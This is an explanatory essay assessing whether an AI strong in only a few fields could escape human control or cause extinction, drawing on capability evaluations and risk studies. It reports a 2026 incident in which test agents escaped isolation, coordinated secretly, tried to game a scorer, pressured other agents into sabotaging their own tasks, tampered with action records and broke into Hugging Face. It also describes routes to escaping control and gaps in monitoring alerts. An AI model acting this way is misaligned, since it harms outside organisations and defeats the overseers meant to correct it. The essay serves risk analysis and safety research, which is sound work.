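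People could provide the physical labor, bank accounts and legal identities that an AI lacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models cannot reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. A person could pass these checks on an AI's behalf for a small fee, perhaps without learning what the computers were for. Some people might help without pay because they have become attached to an AI and want to free it from its restrictions.

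However, every helper could also report the plan. If a plan needs ten helpers and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, there is about a 40% chance that at least one does. Luuk adds that deceiving one person shouldn't be enough where an organisation requires several people to approve an important action through separate channels. This is a good argument about well-run organisations, but he accepts that an AI making huge numbers of attempts could get through weak ones faster.

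Other AI systems could do the work that an AI can't do well itself, without a human witnessing it. For example, a system that plans well could give the chemistry to one that is good at chemistry. But something still has to combine their work and recognise bad work in fields where the planner has no skill.

### The Hugging Face incident

The clearest real case of AI systems pooling their abilities comes from July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, and had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. It ran the models as agents, meaning they could use a computer and take many actions in a row. OpenAI intended to keep the agents apart and off the open internet, but they found a way to communicate, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report, OpenAI calls this the first known unauthorised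 attack by a collective of AI agents.

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' messages and reasoning. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board in roughly five days. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

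The attack began with a badly designed test, whose makers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks were impossible to solve in the required way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for a general way to get the automatic scorer to pass them anyway, and they went into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. In their written reasoning, they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned tasks. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours quickly joined in.

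One of the agents became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, which other agents split up and passed on. In a random sample of thirty agents, METR found nine whose work traced back to this coordinator at some point. The agents shared tools and developed conventions for claiming a job or vetoing a risky action, but they still sometimes came into conflict.

Some agents, called "recruiters", also looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. The rest of the group received the results. Some of these experiments would have been useless to a lone agent, because running them would have ruined its own task. METR concludes that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

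The agents gained much more from trying many things at once, sharing what they found and keeping a common record than from covering one another's weaknesses. About 95% of them were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the research model as comparable in scale to Sol.

The 1,200 agents seem to have been hardly better than one at catching a mistake they shared. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out the answers the scorer required. They thought these answers were useless because they expected the scorer to check how each agent had obtained its answer. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat this check. METR understands that OpenAI had never implemented it, so the answers would have worked.

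OpenAI and METR describe the attack's success differently. OpenAI writes that the collective "successfully completed its objectives". METR reports that the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period it investigated, and that some of their coordination may have been a distraction. OpenAI's phrase is fair if the objective was to get into Hugging Face, where the agents ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories, but it is wrong about what they went there to achieve.

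METR's evidence is also limited because its investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied on AI agents to read most of the material. They warn that these agents made errors and may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the activity was.

Even so, the incident is good evidence that AI systems can do things together that they could not do separately, but much weaker evidence that such systems could defeat humanity. Every step took place on computers, in the field the test was measuring. The agents did not have to run a laboratory, build anything or keep a power station working. They also depended on OpenAI's machines. Early on July 12, many of their runs ended at once, for reasons METR could not determine. All the attack's main coordinators disappeared, and activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply.

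METR did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents all at once. In a test OpenAI designed afterwards, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they had ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. This is reassuring about ChatGPT, but it is weaker evidence about models that companies run internally with fewer safeguards, such as those involved in the attack. One of the investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one.

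### Gaps that may be harder to fill

This incident suggests that long-term memory is easier to replace than GPT-5's score of zero implies. When a technical reset wiped an agent's recent history, its messages stayed on the board. One agent also gave a dossier of its research to a newcomer with the same task, and the newcomer later became the coordinator. But a model that reads its old notes has the same underlying skills as before, and more text to get through, whereas a surgeon who operates for a year improves in ways that no notebook can record. Notes may be enough for a plan that uses skills the AI already has, but they are less likely to be enough if it has to learn a new skill along the way.

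Even a skilled agent is likely to make a mistake somewhere in a long plan, because small chances of error compound. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has less than a 1% chance of finishing 500 steps without a mistake. If another program catches and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, the chance of finishing with no unrepaired mistakes is about 61%. Such checking works well for software, because faulty programs often crash, but badly for decisions whose results appear only months later.

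In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that agents could not yet operate alone for as long as a loss of control would require. They failed at longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to obstacles, although the length of task they could manage had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. This judgement seems out of date after the July attack, in which agents worked on a shared project for days and adapted to many obstacles. They were still far from dependable. Several crashed their own machines during experiments, and the copies of GPT-5.6 Sol that METR used for its analysis made mistakes that METR thought a reasonable human researcher would mostly have avoided.

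Physical work may be the most stubborn gap. Hired people can lend an AI their hands, but they can't make cells grow faster. Luuk, who works at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, gives the example of a new drug, which takes days or weeks to make, weeks or months to test for toxicity and years to take through clinical trials. In his preprint he models a scientist, human or artificial, who has to choose which idea to test next. A fraction r of the ideas are good. The scientist picks the best one with probability β, which stands for intelligence, and otherwise picks at random. The chance of choosing a good idea is then

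β + (1 − β)r

If an ordinary scientist has a β of 0.1 and a superintelligent one has a β of 0.9, the superintelligence finds good ideas 1.7 times as fast when half of all ideas are good (0.95 ÷ 0.55) and 4.8 times as fast when one in ten is. Its advantage can't exceed nine times (0.9 ÷ 0.1), however rare good ideas become. Choosing better ideas also doesn't shorten the tests. In Luuk's simulations, an agent that always chose perfectly needed 9.4 units of time when tests were quick and 902 when each test took a hundred times as long.

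The ceiling of nine comes from the values Luuk chose for the two scientists. For his least intelligent agent, which picks almost entirely at random, the ceiling is a thousand. The model also leaves out the possibility that a cleverer scientist could design one experiment to settle ten questions, which is close to what MIRI expects of a superintelligence. Luuk says the model is not an empirical one of real AI systems. His argument is most convincing in a simpler form, which is that a plan requiring new physical science needs equipment and time, and extra copies of an AI are a poor substitute for either.

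### Which combination would be enough

To know which gaps matter, we would need to know which skills are essential. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven capabilities relevant to loss of control, while noting that the list is incomplete:

- Agentic capabilities: acting alone, making plans, using tools and pursuing goals despite obstacles.
- Deception: systematically producing false beliefs in others.
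- Theory of mind: inferring what people believe and want, and predicting how they will reason.
- Situational awareness: using information about itself and its circumstances, such as whether it is being tested.
- Oversight evasion: getting around or disabling monitoring.
- Persuasion: convincing people to believe or do things.
- Autonomous replication and adaptation: creating or maintaining copies or variants of itself.

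Experts disagree about which combination of capabilities an AI would need to escape human control, and how strong each would have to be. The AI would also need a tendency to use them against people's wishes and the opportunity to do so. The list covers what an AI might need to escape control, and it leaves out biology, weapons design and engineering. An AI that escaped might still lack the means to kill everyone or to survive without people.

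The report found only early forms of these capabilities, mostly in laboratory experiments where the models failed in basic ways or got caught. According to the report, current systems could not use several of them together over long periods in the real world. The July agents did combine several of them, at least crudely. They planned together, persuaded one another to take risks and reasoned about how OpenAI would score them. They also tampered with records of their own actions, though METR saw this succeed only in small tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out in August, still describes current capabilities as insufficient for loss of control. But it cites the February report for this, so it isn't an independent assessment.

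Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence more strictly and reached a more cautious verdict. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, they examined 19 studies of eight properties that overlap heavily with the seven above. They asked whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, covered the whole property and produced results that would hold outside the laboratory. They call loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence supports it but has serious flaws, and they stress that this is not an estimate of how likely it is. The models they covered date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the review leaves out everything that happened this summer.

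Uuk and colleagues found that the evidence leaned slightly against models having situational awareness, whereas the international report found leading models starting to show it reliably. The findings may differ partly because the standards did. Uuk and colleagues worry that a model may repeat memorised facts about itself without real self-knowledge, while the international report counts a model's remark that a task looks like a test as evidence of situational awareness. The second standard seems more useful for judging danger, because an AI that behaves well only during tests is a problem whether or not it has self-knowledge. Uuk and colleagues also assess each property separately and do not model how the properties combine, so their review doesn't show how much strength in one would make up for weakness in another.

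Luuk does try to say how the requirements fit together. He sets out conditions that would jointly be enough for a fast catastrophe, where "fast" means anything from minutes to a couple of weeks:

1. A superintelligent agent exists.
2. It either has the knowledge it needs already or can acquire it quickly.
3. It can quickly turn that knowledge into control over something capable of causing a catastrophe.
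4. Together, the knowledge and the control make it competent to cause one.
5. It quickly uses that competence to do so.

(Luuk counts six conditions, because he treats having the knowledge and acquiring it separately.) These conditions are sufficient, but not all of them are necessary. Preventing one of them would block this route, but a slower catastrophe or an accident could still happen. The chain also starts from superintelligence, so it doesn't directly cover a limited AI.

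Luuk's account of competence applies more widely. He gives intelligence (I), knowledge (K) and control (C) scores between 0 and 1, where control means the range of actions that the AI is able and permitted to take, and combines them as

I × K × C + K × C + C

If control is zero, the total is zero, however intelligent the AI is, but if intelligence is zero, the last two terms remain. A system that scores 0.1 for intelligence, 0.5 for knowledge and 0.9 for control has a total of about 1.4. A system with the same knowledge that scores 1 for intelligence but only 0.1 for control has a total of 0.2. On this account, other strengths can make up for weak intelligence but not for a lack of control.

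Luuk built that result into the formula, which he calls an accounting device, not a calibrated law. As historical evidence, he cites rulers of ordinary ability who did enormous harm after inheriting an autocratic state. Because those rulers still had general human competence, their example supports the claim that control can make up for a lack of brilliance, but doesn't support the claim that it can make up for a lack of that competence.

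Control is also hard to separate from skill when the skill is breaking into computers. Luuk considers the objection that every complex system has a flaw that a sufficiently clever AI could use to take control. He replies that the AI would have to find the flaw, have the means to exploit it and act before defenders responded, and that each depends on how people built the system. The July agents did all three against parts of Hugging Face, starting from access that OpenAI had meant to keep very limited. A weapons system that needs two people to turn physical keys would be a much harder target, but at least on ordinary computer networks, one strong skill can give an AI control that nobody intended it to have.

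## What strength in a single field can do: research, biology, computer attacks, persuasion and replication

An AI can make up for its weaknesses only if it is strong enough in at least one field. Researchers have measured the best systems' abilities in research, biology, computer attacks, persuasion and self-replication, and the scores have mostly risen quickly. But each score comes from a task that somebody designed and set up, and an AI that does well on such a task may still be far from able to kill everyone or take permanent control.

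### Research

An AI that could do original research might be able to remove its own weaknesses, or build another system without them. In most tests of this ability, an agent tries to improve a number, such as how fast a small model trains. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on research in which nobody can say in advance what to measure.

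An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to answer the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. One paper was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when new data differ from the data a model expects. The agent had six days to answer each question, with internet access, $3,000 to spend on its own model and separate credit for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

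The agents did all the engineering except for one software fault that people had to fix. They read the literature, repaired broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Of the eleven collaborators who answered a question beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. But the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The main problem was poor judgement. The agents began with ideas similar to the original authors', then dropped them after small, weak experiments. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both spent less than half their model budgets. AI reviewing tools raised many of the objections that human experts later raised, but the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of changing the experiments.

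Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. A second run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software, failed in much the same way. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much AI development depends on open-ended research and how much on improving a known metric. If it depends mostly on improving known metrics, agents that are good at engineering but have poor judgement could greatly speed up AI development while people choose the questions.

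The result may also be out of date. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that almost all such tests used models older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Apart from a set of mathematics problems, it found one test of scientific work that covers both of these models. Opus 4.8 scored 10% on it, GPT-5.6 Sol 22%, Fable 5.1 53% and Astra 65%, though the developers reported the Fable and Astra scores themselves. The rise is large enough that we may learn little about Astra from the rejection of Opus 4.8's papers. The tendency to stop too soon seems more persistent. *Into the Unknown* (2026) sets open scientific problems for agents that were considered leading in August, and in its early experiments agents often ended a session without handing in complete work.

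An agent that abandons its best idea after one weak experiment falls far short of what Critch and Krueger call technological autonomy. Even excellent AI research would not kill anyone by itself. If it produced a much more general successor, the danger would come from that successor rather than from the limited system that did the research.

### Biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on whether AI helps beginners do hazardous laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading AI models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran with their safety filters off. Everyone worked alone on five tasks modelled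 on the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The trial found no benefit from AI, but it had too few successes to detect one reliably. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial on the assumption that about 40% of the people with AI and 19% of the others would succeed. With only nine successes in total, it had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

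The rest of the data suggest a modest benefit. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. People with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense for work that depends on seeing how someone else holds the equipment.

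The trial made the work too easy, because participants had a working laboratory and a stock of materials and never had to join the steps into one continuous process. But it may also have understated the danger, because the participants were beginners using models that are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

Later evidence suggests that AI helps much more with written and computer-based biology tasks than with laboratory work. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with AI as for people with only the internet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites another study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on a range of computer-based tasks. The review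 adds that people with some university training may gain more than beginners, because they ask more precise questions and can recognise a bad answer. No trial on this scale has measured how much AI helps such people in the laboratory.

The newest result, also about planning, comes from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026). The AI company Reflection compared novices who planned with an early version of its Beam model and novices who used an existing model, Kimi K3. Reflection concludes that neither model materially helps novices, but the evidence seems too thin to support that. The sample was small, one result was an outlier, and comparing two AI models is a poor way to measure how much either helps. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

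If a future AI let thousands of people make a known virus, the result could be a terrible pandemic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. But humanity has already survived the known viruses. To cause extinction, somebody would have to design something much worse without being able to test it on a population, and it would have to reach people who were hiding from it.

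### Computer attacks

AI is closer to doing real damage through computer attacks than through biology, because it can carry out a whole computer attack itself. AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to test this ability. AISI explains that even very hard hacking puzzles test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack combines dozens of steps. The simulated attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

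In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon succeeded in 2 of 10. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10. It was also the first model to complete a second network, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

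If all 32 steps were equally hard and a single failure ended the attempt, a 30% success rate would mean about 96% reliability at each step, and a 60% success rate about 98%. So quite a small gain in reliability was enough to double the number of successful attacks. By the same arithmetic, an attack ten times as long would succeed less than 1% of the time. (An agent that can retry a failed step would do better.)

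Models have kept improving since then. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The ability also spreads fast. AISI found that GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, got as far through The Last Ones as a leading Anthropic model released less than seven months earlier. Once thousands of people have copied such a model, nobody can withdraw it the way a company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers.

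The simulated networks were easier to attack than many real ones. AISI describes them as small and undefended, and it gave the models initial access. The attack on Hugging Face in July is more worrying in this respect, because the agents broke into a working company's systems, which nobody had set up as a target.

Still, an attack on computers can cause extinction only through its physical effects. Long failures of electricity, payments and water treatment in many countries could kill a great many people. But engineers would restore systems from backups and run some by hand, and an AI that brought down the power grid would cut off its own electricity. An AI that quietly kept control of the world's computers would be harder to recover from than one that wrecked them. It would need to go undetected for a long time, or have enough people depend on it that they did not dare to switch it off.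 The Last Ones does not test whether an AI could do either.

### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included four world debating champions and professional canvassers who had held thousands of such conversations. The best performers could win £1,000.

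| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Some of the debaters then spent about eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, but they still trailed it by about four points. In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, while the canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for years, increased it by 6.6 pence.

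The AI seems to have won mainly through volume. It replied with an average of 294 words in less than a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and people could hardly tell the accurate claims from the inaccurate ones. This skill is narrower than Critch and Krueger's social acumen, which requires an AI to manage alliances and rivalries between governments for years.

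Most of the effect also wore off. Among the people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither group had a detectable effect on a new donation. An AI that talked to the same people every week might do much better, but the experiments didn't test that. They also paid people to listen, which a political campaign usually can't do, and nobody used another AI to argue against the first.

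The results count somewhat against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, but they do not refute it. Changing someone's mind about policy, or getting them to give a few pence to charity, is very different from getting an official to hand over an army. However, an AI looking for accomplices would not need to persuade the average person. If one person in ten thousand would help, an AI that could hold a million conversations would find a hundred accomplices, provided the other people didn't report it first.

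### Self-replication

AISI also tests whether models could copy themselves across the internet, using a set of tests called RepliBench. The tests cover the separate skills an AI would need: getting money and computers, getting hold of its own files, setting up a working copy, and keeping that copy running. Success rates on these tests rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025.

High scores on separate skills can overstate an AI's ability to complete a task that requires all of them. If an AI had an independent 60% chance of completing each of four necessary stages, it would complete all four only about 13% of the time. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) notes that an early-2025 model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks. But this scoring counted a task as solved if any of ten tries worked, so an AI with a 7% chance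 of success on each try would also score above 50%.

AISI cautions that the gains hold only in controlled, simplified environments. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, it judged real-world success unlikely, partly because models struggled to get into new computers and keep their access. This judgement covers models released up to October 2025. AISI also had no evidence of models trying to replicate without prompting. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, published in May, claims the first test in which AI both broke into a machine and set up a full working copy of itself there. Models have become much better at breaking into computers, so the most important weakness AISI identified is probably shrinking.

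Even so, a program that copies itself falls far short of the resource-consuming machine that Critch and Krueger imagined. Its copies compete for computers that people build, power and repair. Large models also need expensive chips, most of which sit in data centres whose owners pay for the electricity. The worst plausible result of replication alone is a population of unwanted programs that people can't completely remove. That could make another danger much harder to stop, but it would not by itself make the planet uninhabitable.

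### How hard it would be to kill everyone

Sienicki and Sienicki point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) that anyone who argues AI could cause human extinction has to explain why people would fail to stop the disaster and why no survivors could adapt to it.

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American institute known for its work on national security, tried to refute the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Their report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), examines whether nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate heating of the climate could kill everyone, and what AI would add to each. A RAND scientist presents the work to a general audience in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*.

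RAND judged that some people would probably survive a nuclear war, even if an AI launched every existing weapon, because humans are so numerous and widely spread. It considered engineered pathogens a more serious extinction threat. But a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave about 800,000 people, and to cause extinction an attacker would have to find the communities that had cut themselves off.

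The climate scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. An actor who mass-produced gases with an extreme warming effect could make the Earth too hot for people to live on. The researchers accepted that "this scenario does present a true extinction threat", as quoted in The Sociable, but found it unclear how AI would be instrumental in it. This method is more threatening than a pathogen because isolation doesn't protect people from an uninhabitable planet.

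In all three scenarios, RAND concluded that extinction was not plausible unless somebody was deliberately trying to cause it. The study identifies four things that an AI would need:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over important physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection;
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

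Tests of computer attacks cover only part of the second requirement, and tests of persuasion only part of the third. None of the five tests measures whether an AI could keep power stations, mines and chip factories running after their workers had died. A system strong in one field seems unlikely to meet this requirement. An AI that didn't need to outlive its victims would not have to meet it, but would have to kill everyone before its own machines failed.

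RAND acknowledged that combining methods might make extinction easier, according to The Sociable. If one attack left one person in ten thousand alive, and a second, independent attack left one in ten thousand of those survivors, about 80 people would remain. But the attacks would not be independent, because the survivors of the first would mostly be the most isolated and best prepared people, who would also be more likely to survive the second.

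The requirement of intent is the most doubtful part of RAND's conclusion. The researchers reasoned that nobody could change the climate on that scale by accident, since it would require hiding the work from human observers. This assumes that the observers could stop the work if they noticed it. In Critch's Production Web, people notice too late to stop the factories, and no system aims to kill anyone. RAND's study is good evidence that a limited AI would struggle to exterminate humanity while people were still in charge, but it doesn't show what might happen after they had lost control.

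### Losing control without dying out

The reply *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* is based on that gap. In the discussion below it, a defender of the reply argues that killing people is easy once you rule them. An AI in control could order some people to make weapons and use them on the rest, and it would not need to hurry.

This is a fair objection to RAND's scenarios. An AI that ruled people could also leave its maintenance to them, so it would not need to run an industrial economy by itself until the very end. But the objection only shows that extinction would be easier for an AI that already ruled people, not that a limited AI could gain that power more easily.

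Permanent loss of control seems to require less than extinction does, since it could happen gradually and without any disaster, as Kulveit and colleagues describe. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a system can be hard to control without surpassing people in every field, if enough people use it or it is connected to important decisions.

An AI that took control this way would not have to reach every island and bunker. But to rule permanently, it would have to survive every later rebellion, breakdown and change of circumstances, whereas extinction has to succeed only once. If people had a 1% chance each year of regaining control, they would have about a 63% chance of doing so within a century and would almost certainly succeed within a thousand years. They would probably have a better chance against an AI with large gaps in its abilities, unless it could fill those gaps or human rulers kept it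 in power.

### The fields compared

The table's last column gives a rough judgement of the worst that could plausibly happen if a system were very strong in one field and got no unusual help in the others.

| Field | Measured ability | Missing steps | Plausible worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Did the engineering for two AI studies, but the papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6 | Judging which ideas to pursue; physical experiments | A more general successor that people cannot control |
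| Biology | 5.2% of novices with AI completed the core tasks, against 6.6% without it; larger gains in written work | Practical skill; materials; a pathogen far worse than known ones; reaching isolated people | A pandemic with very many deaths, but also many survivors |
| Computer attacks | Finished a 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts | Beating strong defences; controlling weapons or factories; preventing repairs | Long failures of essential services in many countries |
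| Persuasion | Beat four groups of people by 4.6 to 8.2 points in short text conversations | Lasting effects; access to powerful people; a strategy that holds for years | Decisive help for a person or group seizing power |
| Self-replication | Over 60% on tests of separate skills | Keeping real computers for long periods; electricity and repairs without people | Programs that people cannot completely remove |

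On this evidence, an AI strong in a single field could kill the most people through biology, while persuasion and computer attacks are more likely to make people lose control. None of the five fields seems enough by itself to cause extinction.

However, strength in one field can supply a missing step in another. An AI that breaks into computers, for example, gets the machines it needs to copy itself. But someone or something has to choose the plan that connects these abilities and notice when it isn't working. Kirgis and colleagues' agents were especially bad at this. They could carry out nearly every step but stuck with a poor plan for days after identifying its flaws in their own reviews.

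## Whether people would notice in time and could still stop it

How much harm a limited AI could do depends partly on how people respond. A system with a few great strengths and poor judgement may be easy to deal with if people notice the danger early and act, but it could do far more damage if they notice too late or do nothing.

### Three reasons why people might fail to stop an AI

People use the word "unstoppable" for three different situations. They may be physically unable to stop a system, whatever they agree to do. They may be able to stop it by acting together, but fail to reach an agreement or keep to it. Or they may be able to agree and act, but decide that the losses from stopping it would be too great.

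Under Critch and Krueger's definition, an AI is prepotent only if people would be physically unable to stop it even if they all agreed to. Critch described a persuasive AI politician to the Future of Life Institute, saying that everybody wants it to stop but "nobody can manage to coordinate long enough to stop it". Lasting cooperation could probably defeat this AI, so it does not meet the definition.

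Critch gives electricity as an example of a technology that humanity could probably give up, but only with great difficulty. He then calls this kind of dependence "a major mechanism by which an AI technology can be prepotent". This is looser than his own definition, because dependence makes a technology hard to stop, not impossible. The distinction would matter less if most people would starve without the system.

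| Why people don't stop the AI | Critch's example | Prepotent by the formal definition? | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| They physically cannot | A self-copying factory defended by nuclear weapons | Yes, if its defences hold | Never building it |
| They cannot agree | A persuasive AI that divides its opponents | No | Treaties and emergency plans made in advance |
| They will not pay the cost | Giving up electricity | No | Keeping alternatives in working order |

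A risk estimate can depend heavily on what counts as being unable to stop a system. Suppose, using invented figures, that a dangerous system is in use, people know about it, and there is a 2% chance that stopping it is physically impossible. If it is possible, there is a 20% chance that governments fail to agree to stop it. If they agree in principle, there is a 25% chance that they refuse to accept the losses that stopping it would cause. The chance that nobody stops the system is then 2% counting only physical impossibility, about 22% counting failure to agree as well, and about 41% counting all three. Two people could accept all of these figures and still report risks that differ by a factor of about twenty.

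An AI also needs much less ability to become too essential to stop than to become physically unstoppable. Electricity has no intelligence, yet hardly anyone would vote to give it up. A program far below human level could become just as hard to abandon if enough hospitals, banks and power stations relied on it.

However, these failures may be less permanent. If people had a 10% chance each year of agreeing to stop a harmful system, it would have an 81% chance of still running after two years, but only about a 0.5% chance after fifty. A failure to agree is therefore most dangerous when the damage is fast, or when the system makes agreement harder over time. Critch thought there was still hope on climate change because he believed humanity could still stop it if everybody agreed to.

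Critch and Krueger mention a case in which people could prevent their own extinction at every stage but fail to do so "right to the very end". They say this case may be very important, but they set it aside. Setting it aside kept their report focused but left out a way for a weak AI to contribute to extinction without overpowering anyone.

Other people use a much looser standard for loss of control. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that a United Nations scientific panel defined it in September as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says that "significant loss of control events" are already happening, and he cites the July attack on Hugging Face. His claim is reasonable by the panel's standard, but the attack came nowhere near prepotence, since OpenAI could still pause the research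 systems involved, and did.

### Power that developers do not recognise

People can't decide to stop a dangerous system if they don't know it is dangerous. Critch and Krueger call it "unrecognised prepotence" when developers fail to realise, before or after deploying their AI, that it is or will become prepotent.

A company might release a system that people can easily stop but that later becomes unstoppable. The developers may lack information about what has happened to it since its release, ignore the information they have, or study it carefully and still fail to see what is coming. Critch added that they might not have expected people to copy or use the system so much. This seems especially likely with a limited AI, whose power may come mostly from the number of organisations that adopt it, which no test of the software before release could measure.

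Alternatively, the system may already be prepotent when the company releases it, because nobody assessed its power or because the assessment was wrong. Critch and Krueger warn that a system may hide the full range of its abilities, even without any intention to deceive. Suppose developers have 1,000 candidate versions of a model, 100 of which are dangerous, and their tests catch 90 of the dangerous ones. After they discard those 90, 10 of the remaining 910 versions are dangerous. The share of dangerous versions has fallen from 10% to about 1%, but the tests cannot catch any of the 10 that remain.

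In either case, the developers have done their safety work under what Critch and Krueger call "invalid assumptions". This matters for monitoring like the kind OpenAI introduced this summer. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), automated systems inspect what the models do, and OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert suggests a serious security breach, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

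An hour is enough time if a model takes a day to break into another company's computers, but not if it takes ten minutes. A team that misjudged the model's speed could test the alarm thoroughly, find that it worked as planned, and still be unprotected.

Critch and Krueger called for a rigorous scientific theory of how to recognise when an AI is or might become prepotent, but nobody has produced one. AI companies instead test for particular dangerous abilities.

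### Danger thresholds for separate fields

A developer who waited for human-level AI before taking precautions could overlook a system that was extremely good at one dangerous task and poor at most others. OpenAI and Anthropic have avoided this mistake by setting separate thresholds for fields such as cyberattacks and biology.

OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*, OpenAI says that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find new weaknesses in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without a person directing each stage. OpenAI had begun to treat this level as possible on August 7, when it extended its monitoring to every use of Astra that involved tools, without first having to settle whether Astra was AGI.

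Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two levels of AI capability for chemical and biological weapons. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A CB-2 model could do the work of experts whose scarcity is the main obstacle to developing new weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

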